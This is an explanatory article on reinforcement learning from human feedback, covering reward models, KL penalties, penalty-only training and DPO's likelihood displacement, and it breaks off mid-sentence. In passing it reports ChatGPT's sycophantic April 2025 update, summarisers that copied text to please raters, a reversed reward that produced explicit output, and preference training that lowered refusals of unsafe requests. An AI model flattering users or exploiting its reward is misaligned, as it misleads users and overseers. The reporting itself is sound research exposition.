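# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: How Penalising Bad Outputs Improves a Pre-trained Model and Where Quality Falls Short

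## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how does a judgement become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a program makes attempts, receives a number for each one (the reward), and changes so that attempts like the highly rewarded ones become more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. No formula exists for the quality of a condolence letter or a news summary, so in RLHF people compare outputs and pick the better ones. A separate model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions become the reward. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the other models trained with RLHF.

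### What pre-training produces

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. Given any opening, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the text that people wrote. The result is a base model. To make it write, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

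That objective favours only resemblance to human writing. People write false things, rude things and gibberish, so a base model that has learned its task well gives all of these some probability. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes problems with training models to imitate human summaries, and these apply to any training that maximises the likelihood of human text. Such training treats an invented fact and an ill-chosen synonym as the same sort of error, and it pushes the model to reproduce poor examples along with good ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the more general point that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

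Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, internet gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped. After "What is the capital of France?", a base model may produce a question about the capital of Germany instead of answering, because a list of quiz questions is a plausible continuation.

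Format is only part of the reason that a model can hold an answer and fail to give it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it, which ordinary tests do not. By its definition, a model *encodes* a fact if it usually gets the fact right when shown the original Wikipedia passage leading up to it. The model *knows* the fact only if it also correctly answers four free-standing questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first generating intermediate reasoning. Such reasoning recovered 40–65%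 of the facts that models encoded but could not give directly.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied the same gap using the models' internal activity. They asked three small open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones based on a model's internal activity, using separate training questions so that it could not memorise the answers. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any score built from the model's output probabilities. The relative improvement averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries.

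Both groups worked with models that had already been through post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pre-training. Their figures show that a model can store a fact but fail to state it, though they are not enough to determine which stage of training is responsible.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern for most later work. They started from GPT-3, then OpenAI's base model, hired about 40 contractors, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

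The contractors began by writing good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user supplies). The base model then trained on these demonstrations with the same next-token objective as before, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Lambert describes two changes from pre-training that matter in practice. Special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's, and only the tokens of the answer count towards the training objective, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. After SFT, the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

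Imitation has limits, however, because somebody has to write every answer and a demonstration contains no information about which answers to avoid. A model's skill at predicting demonstrations is also a loose guide to how much people like its answers. The InstructGPT models got worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after one pass through the data, but human ratings kept improving with further passes.

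Comparisons provide information that the demonstrations lack. For about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor between four and nine answers generated by their models and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise judgements, and a ranking of nine yields 36. They asked for rankings instead of marks out of ten because people struggle to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Comparisons are easier to give, but they are noisy too. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

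The next step turns the rankings into a reward. Ouyang and colleagues took a model that had been through SFT, removed the final layer, which converts internal activity into next-token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. The result is a reward model: it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. To fit the scores to the judgements, they used a rule that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

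$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $1/(1 + e^{-1.5}) \approx 1/1.223 \approx 0.82$, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A 82% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the difference between two players' points.

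Training runs the formula backwards. The judgements are known, and the scores have to fit them. For each pair the reward model incurs a loss of

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

and training changes its parameters to make the total loss small. In the example above, if the contractor did choose A, the loss is 0.20. If the contractor chose B, it is 1.70. The force with which a judgement pushes the two scores apart equals one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the choice actually made, which comes to 0.18 in the expected case and 0.82 in the surprising one. A surprise therefore moves the scores about four and a half times as hard as a confirmation.

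### Why a score is always relative

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by convention, and they shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. A negative score on that scale means "worse than a typical demonstration" rather than bad in absolute terms. Every comparison is also between two answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the judgements equally well. If a poem scores 3 and a piece of tax advice scores 1, the comparisons don't show that the poem is better.

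In RLHF, a "bad" answer is one that people liked less than the alternatives they were shown. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct. If four answers all misdate a treaty, a contractor may reasonably rank first the one that is only a year off, and the reward model learns to score it highly. Likewise, when a contractor ranks nine sound answers, one must come last, and the training data record it as the loser of eight comparisons.

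The formula also makes assumptions about people that are not quite true, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two ways they fail. First, preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different feature decides each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce such preferences. Second, people differ from one another. If 60% of raters firmly prefer blunt advice and 40% firmly prefer gentle advice, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. The gap would be the same if every rater leaned only slightly towards bluntness, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two cases from pairwise choices alone.

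### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Once the reward model exists, training can continue for a while without new human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues had the SFT model answer another 31,000 unlabelled prompts, and the reward model scored each complete answer. They used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation to adjust the SFT model so that high-scoring answers became more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. They could then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers, train a new reward model, and repeat the process.

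Left to itself this procedure drifts. The reward model is reliable only on text like the text it trained on, and a model that chases the score will eventually wander into text of another kind. Engineers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model. Write $r$ for the reward model's score of an answer, $p_{\text{now}}$ for the probability that the current model gives that answer to the prompt, and $p_{\text{start}}$ for the probability that the starting model gives it. The reward becomes

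$$R = r - \beta\,(\log p_{\text{now}} - \log p_{\text{start}}).$$

The difference between the two logarithms, averaged over the current model's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is why the term is called the "KL penalty". Its weight is β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the difference is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. An answer that has become less likely gains a small amount of reward.

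According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from settling on a single way of answering and keeps its outputs within the range that the reward model has seen. Ziegler and colleagues' raters judged only the style of a passage, such as how cheerful it was, so the penalty also kept the cheerful passages coherent and on topic by holding the model close to the original. The penalised objective has an exact optimal solution, which direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses to skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

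### Where the method came from

RLHF started with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train programs on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down or demonstrate, such as a backflip. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, usually within five seconds. A reward model learned from these choices while the program trained to earn the model's rewards. Feedback covered less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a new behaviour like the backflip. Earlier researchers had trained programs on human ratings and rankings, but on much simpler tasks.

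Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a pre-trained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They asked raters to choose the best of four continuations, and 5,000 choices were enough to change the model's style. Summarisation worked less well. After 60,000 choices, the models became what the team called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source, and the raters liked the result. In response, Stiennon and colleagues supervised raters much more closely and collected comparisons in large batches, releasing a dataset of 64,832. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned by imitation alone. InstructGPT then extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds, and people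 clearly preferred its answers to GPT-3's.

### Who does the judging in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories still buy human comparisons, which are expensive. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing around $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with data delivered weekly and much of the early data wasted while the buyer and vendor agree on what counts as a good answer. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, though training commonly uses only which answer they preferred. The answers compared should come from the model in training or a close relative, because model families differ in how they answer. As of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with its full human preference data and the method used to collect it, and outsiders do not know how leading companies balance human judgements against automated ones.

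Users also judge outputs. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, a post about a faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025, describes two ways the company uses these judgements. It shows candidate models to a small share of users and looks at their side-by-side preferences, thumbs up or down ratings, and patterns of use. In the April update, it also used the thumbs ratings in training as an additional reward. As Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported, OpenAI later concluded that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, and it withdrew the update. Unlike in a side-by-side comparison, a user giving a thumbs up or down sees only one answer.

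A growing share of the judging is done by AI graders, which are language models that score answers by rules that people or other models have written. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the grader is an OpenAI model with open weights. It reads the user's message, the answer and a written rubric, then gives a mark from 1 to 5. Subtracting one and dividing by four turns the mark into a reward between 0 and 1. The 30,823 prompts came from two well-known collections of human preferences, but the reinforcement-learning stage did not use the human verdicts.

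More elaborate rubrics break quality into separate items for each prompt. In the scheme that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, every item $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable, and the grader marks it present ($g_k = 1$) or absent ($g_k = 0$). The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

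Suppose a medical question carries 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor, and −2 for inventing a reference. An answer that gives the right dose, omits the advice and invents nothing earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. This score is absolute, since it measures an answer against a list rather than against another answer, but training often makes it relative again. The algorithm in both of these papers, group relative policy optimisation, draws several answers to the same prompt (eight, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*) and credits or penalises each by comparing it with the group's average. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, the results then depend on the quality of the grader.

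Some tasks can be scored without subjective judgement. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. These scores are called verifiable rewards. They involve no human feedback in the ordinary sense, although somebody still has to decide whether style, consistency or length should count alongside correctness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that verifiable rewards combine well with rewards based on judgement. It cites one experiment in which verifiable rewards for closed problems plus rubric rewards for open questions did better than either alone, and another in which rubrics caught spurious reasoning steps that a check of the final answer would have missed.

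Finished models combine these kinds of training. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs and then some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relied mainly on verifiable rewards and added preference-based reward models only in its last stage. Several developers in 2026 first train a set of specialist models and then teach a single model to match them, with nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. It is therefore seldom possible to tell from a released product's behaviour which kind of reward produced a given strength or fault. Experiments that vary one reward at a time are better evidence, and many of the cleanest ones use checkable answers instead of human feedback.

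### Yardsticks of quality

Whether training has improved a model depends on what one measures, and the common measures do not always move together.

The most direct measure of quality is how people rate individual answers. Researchers report it as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer to another's, or as an average mark, often from 1 to 7. A rating combines many qualities. Stiennon and colleagues asked separately about coverage, accuracy and coherence, and they found that their models' summaries had also grown longer. Adjusting for length cut the preference for these summaries over human-written ones by about five percentage points, though people still preferred the larger model's summaries roughly 65% of the time. Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing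 training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward and the evaluation measured somewhat different things.

Correctness is a stricter standard, but it applies only where a right answer exists. Contractors labelled about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's data as open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have no answer key, and about 18% as classification or question answering. Even when a prompt has a right answer, a rater can still prefer a wrong answer that reads better.

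A third measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single sample. Researchers use large values of k to test what a model can produce at all, rather than what it usually produces. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at larger k. For example, a model that solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.2 has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of about 89%, since the chance of ten straight failures is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If training leaves it solving 40 of the problems with probability 0.9 and the other 60 never, pass@1 rises to 36% and pass@10 falls to 40%. The trained model is then better for a user who reads one answer but much worse for one who can check ten.

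Pass@k can miss knowledge that a model has, even when k is very large. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, all 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions. These all count as failures under pass@1,000, including those where the classifier ranked the right answer first when given it as a candidate.

Diversity is the variety among a model's answers to the same prompt. One can measure it by counting the distinct answers in a batch of samples or by computing their average similarity. Diversity is useful when someone wants story ideas, or when repeated attempts at a hard problem might eventually succeed, but not when someone wants the answer to a sum. Ratings of single answers cannot show a loss of diversity, because a model that tells everyone the same excellent story will keep winning comparisons.

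Calibration, finally, is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence may be the probability the model assigns to its answer or a figure included in its response. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time on questions where its confidence is 90%. Training can also improve accuracy while making calibration worse. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while average confidence rises from 60% to 95%, more answers are right, but a user who relies on the stated confidence to decide which answers to check will miss far more errors.

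## How does penalising a bad answer change what the model says?

A language model writes one token at a time, so a penalty on a bad answer has to work through the probabilities of single tokens. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and again only the differences between scores matter. Since the probabilities must add up to one, lowering one token's probability always raises the probability of at least one other token.

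### The penalty on a single token

Suppose the model wrote token $y$ in an answer that then earned a bad reward. Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers $p_y$ fastest. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, work out what this does to each token. For a step of size η,

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\, p_y(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\, p_y\, p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v.$$

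The penalised token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to the probability that its token already had.

Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives Sydney a probability of 0.6, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. It writes Sydney and receives a penalty. With a step size of 2, Sydney's logit changes by −2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or −0.48. Canberra's rises by 2 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.36, and Melbourne's rises by 0.12. After the softmax, the probabilities are about 0.41 for Sydney, 0.47 for Canberra and 0.12 for Melbourne. Canberra is now the most likely answer and gains 88% of the probability that Sydney lost.

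The penalty contained no information about Canberra. If the model had started with Melbourne at 0.3 and Canberra at 0.1, the same penalty would have made Melbourne the most likely answer. A penalty only indicates what to avoid, and what replaces it depends on what the model learned earlier, mostly in pre-training. Penalties therefore work well when the model's second most likely answer is good, and poorly when that answer is just as wrong as the first.

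The factor $(1-p_y)$ partly protects tokens the model is sure of. Wrong answers consist mostly of ordinary words in ordinary grammar, and the penalty falls on those tokens too. But a token with a probability of 0.99 is pushed down by only about 0.01 times the step size, compared with 0.25 times for a token at 0.5. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is how a model can learn from wrong answers without unlearning ordinary language.

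Researchers penalised language models' tokens before anyone had built a chatbot with RLHF. Models of the late 2010s often repeated a phrase in a loop when they always chose the most likely next token. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) blamed the usual objective, which only trains a model to raise the probability of its training text. They added a term to the loss, $-\log(1-p_c)$, for each token $c$ that had already appeared in the passage and was not the correct next one. The term pushes the token's logit down by an amount proportional to $p_c$, so it mainly affects the repeats that the model is most likely to produce. The trained models repeated themselves much less. This penalty needed no human judges, because a program can detect repetition.

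### Whole answers under a KL penalty

Raters and reward models judge whole answers, and RLHF balances their scores against the KL penalty. The balance has an exact solution. Write $p(y)$ for the current model's probability of answer $y$, with $r$ and $p_{\text{start}}$ the reward and the starting probability as before. Training tries to maximise the penalised reward, averaged over the model's answers:

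$$J = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)}.$$

The best possible distribution is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{start}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, one takes the starting probability, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward over β, and rescales.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out by working backwards from the answer. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

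$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Substituting this for the reward in $J$ makes the $p_{\text{start}}$ terms cancel and leaves

$$J = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y p(y) \log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}.$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. $J$ is therefore largest when $p = p^*$.

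Consider a prompt with three possible answers: a good one, a bland one and a nonsensical one.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Bland | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Nonsensical | 0.3 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At β = 1 the three products are 0.2 × 2.72, 0.5 × 2.23 and 0.3 × 0.14, or 0.54, 1.11 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives the fourth column. The nonsense has almost disappeared, but the model is blander than before. The bland answer has gained more probability than the good one because it started out more likely and its reward is nearly as high. The good answer overtakes it only when β falls below about 0.22. Gross faults are easy to remove under this formula, but moving from acceptable to excellent answers requires either a lower β or a reward that separates the two more sharply.

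As β shrinks towards zero, the model is held less closely to the starting model, and all the probability moves to the single highest-scoring answer, so variety disappears. No finite penalty reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero, so nonsense remains possible in principle. A reward also can't help an answer that the starting model would never give, because multiplying a starting probability of zero still gives zero.

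Adding 2 to all three rewards would raise the nonsense answer's reward from −2 to 0 and the others to 3 and 2.8. Every product would grow by the same factor, and dividing by $Z$ would cancel that factor. The probabilities in the table would not change, so at the optimum, penalising the bad answer has the same effect as rewarding the other two.

Reversing the sign of the rewards in the table, with β = 1, would raise the probability of the nonsense answer to 88%. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the reward in this way when they changed their code during their work on cheerful text. They noted that this would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL term, and the text stayed fluent. Their instructions had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to write those, however innocent the opening. The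 team was asleep while the model trained and found the problem only when training had finished.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well the hypothesis accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum this way. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the updated belief.

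Suppose nonsense is banned outright, so the factor is 0 for nonsense and 1 for everything else. The probabilities of the good and bland answers then rise from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.29 and 0.71, keeping their ratio. Sampling from the original model and discarding every nonsensical answer would give the same proportions. A graded reward works like a softer filter, which discards some answers more often than others.

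Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to frame the training of language models. Maximising reward alone leads to a model that produces only the top-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A related method that also pulls the model towards a target distribution, but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to RLHF. They infer that the pull towards a target is what makes RLHF effective. They acknowledge that the Bayesian account does not explain why, in a 2022 Anthropic experiment, reward during RLHF grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

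The formula also describes an optimum that training may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that the equivalence holds as training converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. Developers who train on checkable answers often use a tiny β or none. Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.001 in some runs. At that value the formula would give wrong answers essentially no probability, but their models still made mistakes. When training stops that far short of the optimum, the result depends on the updates made along the way, and rewarding good answers no longer has the same effect as penalising bad ones.

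### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones separately. They used checkable answers rather than human feedback, so they could score each one as right (+1) or wrong (−1). The model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. One version of the model then learned only from the correct answers and another only from the wrong ones. Other versions learned from both, using two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Every token in an answer received that answer's reward.

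The model that only ever received penalties became much better at mathematics. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the MATH test problems were as follows, in per cent:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
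| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |

Training with penalties alone came within a percentage point of the standard algorithms on a single attempt and beat them when the model had many attempts. Training on correct answers alone also raised single-attempt accuracy, but with four or more attempts, the resulting model solved fewer problems than the model before this training. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, training with penalties alone raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 46.7% to 53.3%, while training on correct answers alone lowered it to 43.3%. The MATH figures are better evidence, because AIME has just 30 problems and these changes amount to a gain of two problems and a loss of one.

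The token-level formula explains the difference. A reward reverses the signs, so it raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers all the others. Rewarding the 0.6 token in the example above, instead of penalising it, would have changed the probabilities to 0.76, 0.17 and 0.07. In mathematics, the 0.3 token may well begin a second valid solution, but the reward still makes it less likely. Zhu and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. It fell quickly with correct-only training, stayed close to the original level with wrong-only training, and was in between with the standard algorithms. A model also stops receiving penalties on a problem once it stops getting that problem wrong.

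A penalty spreads probability according to what the model has learned. Zhu and colleagues show that rewarding entropy directly would work differently. An entropy bonus lowers the probability of unusually likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones, whether or not they make sense, so it works against what the model has learned.

Results from Zhu and colleagues' second model, Qwen3-4B, show more directly that penalties can bring out an ability the model already has from earlier training. Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. They trained it in the non-thinking mode, and wrong-only training brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, against 94.5% in thinking mode before this training. Correct-only training made its MATH results worse, apparently because it reinforced whatever the model was already doing most. GRPO, which combines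 rewards and penalties, reached 93.9%, so on this model penalties alone did better than rewards alone and about as well as the two together.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, December 2025) tested how far the result extends by repeating the comparison on three models and a different set of mathematics problems. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a model from the same family, correct-only and wrong-only training each helped, though less than both together, and wrong-only training only matched the standard method at 32 attempts. On a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1, either kind alone made it worse. Correct-only training taught Qwen3-8B-Base, a general base model, to guess the final answer without showing any reasoning, while wrong-only training brought no steady progress and eventually made the model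 produce garbled characters.

Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled output to repeated penalties. Each penalty moves probability away from likely tokens, and after enough of them the model starts to produce irrelevant ones. Training only on wrong answers never reinforces a good answer, so this shift can continue even after the model reaches one. Consistent with this explanation, Zhu and colleagues reported that their penalty-only models also began to decline after some hundreds of steps. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, so the length of training may explain part of the disagreement, as may the choice of model.

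The two groups' main claims differ, but both got good results by keeping rewards and giving them less weight than penalties. Zhu and colleagues found that shrinking rewards to a tenth of their normal weight gave the best overall results and avoided the late decline. Tang and colleagues tested this recipe too, and it beat their standard method by about one percentage point on average for each of their three models. In their own trials on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the best setting gave rewards half the weight of penalties. The evidence that penalties suffice by themselves is weak, but there is fairly good evidence that they deserve more weight than rewards for reasoning problems with checkable answers.

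This needs care when applied to human feedback. As Zhu and colleagues note, RLHF commonly subtracts the average reward of a batch, so the same answer can earn a reward at one stage of training and a penalty at another. In the three-answer example, the starting model's average reward is 0, so the bland answer, which scores 0.8, earns a reward of 0.8. By the time the model has reached the probabilities in the last column, the average is 0.95 and the same answer incurs a penalty of 0.15. RLHF therefore does penalise mediocre answers, but only after the worst ones have become rare.

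### Penalties on nearly correct answers

Real training adjusts parameters that all answers share, rather than each logit separately, so penalising one answer can also make similar answers less likely. The simplified account so far has left this out, treating a penalty as lowering the probability of the bad answer and raising the probability of all the others.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how much penalising wrong answers holds back correct ones in training on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They had small models write eight answers to each problem, kept the problems with both right and wrong answers, made a single GRPO update on each, and checked whether the correct answers had become more likely. They reset the model after each problem so that one update could not affect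 the next. For many problems, the correct answers became barely more likely, and for some they became less likely. When Deng and colleagues repeated the update without the penalties, the likelihood of many of those answers rose several times as much.

The wrong answers to the affected problems either contained sound reasoning up to a late mistake or were entirely right but in the wrong format. Every token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty, so training also makes the sound steps less likely, even though they appear in the correct answers too. GRPO makes this worse on easy problems. If seven of eight answers are correct, its normalisation gives the wrong one a push seven times as strong as each correct one gets.

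When Deng and colleagues removed penalties altogether, one model's average performance fell by 1.3%, and on some problems the penalties had helped the correct answers. They had more success reducing the penalty only on the tokens in a wrong answer that most resembled the correct answers. This method outperformed GRPO on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

### How DPO can lower the preferred answer

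A related failure is easier to see in DPO, the method that trains on preference pairs without a reward model. DPO comes straight from the rearranged formula in the proof above, which expresses an answer's reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a constant. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels in any comparison. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

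$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_{\text{now}}(y^+)}{p_{\text{start}}(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{p_{\text{now}}(y^-)}{p_{\text{start}}(y^-)}\right),$$

with $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. Only the gap between the two matters. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while the rejected one falls from 0.05 to 0.005. One has halved and the other has shrunk tenfold, so the gap has widened and the loss counts this as progress. Meanwhile 0.145 of probability has moved to answers that appeared in neither half of the comparison.

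Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, they showed that it can happen even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. In one test, the preferred answer was "No" and the rejected answer was "Never". In the small open model OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

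This happens because of how a network computes logits. The network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers and has another list for each token. To get a token's logit, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on a pair shifts the summary towards the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. For example, suppose "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, −1) and "Yes" is (−1, 1), where the first number stands for negation and the second for mildness. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (0, 1), because the negation they share cancels out and only mildness remains. A shift in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 1 and raises "Yes" by 1, so training separates "No" from "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains the most.

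The displaced probability often moves to harmless alternatives. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants of the same word, with a leading space or a lowercase "y", took its place. They add that DPO's success in general use suggests displacement is often benign.

In one experiment, safety training made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each request, and AI models, rather than people, marked refusals as preferable to compliance. The model already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of requests both answers were refusals, and it was trained to make one refusal more likely and a very similar one less likely. Although nothing in the training data encouraged compliance, the share of requests that the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Google's Gemma-2B-IT,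 the share fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Razin and colleagues then scored each pair by how similar its two answers were in the model's internal activity. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Similarity in wording was a much weaker predictor of the problem. Training relies on the contrast between the answers to distinguish good from bad, so a pair with little contrast may change the model in an arbitrary direction. Human raters who compare two samples from a well-trained model will often see such pairs.

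### Penalties on text that was already unlikely

Penalties can also misfire when the rejected answer is one that the model would hardly ever have given. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the result the squeezing effect. It arises because DPO works with the logarithm of the probability, which changes the token-level formula to

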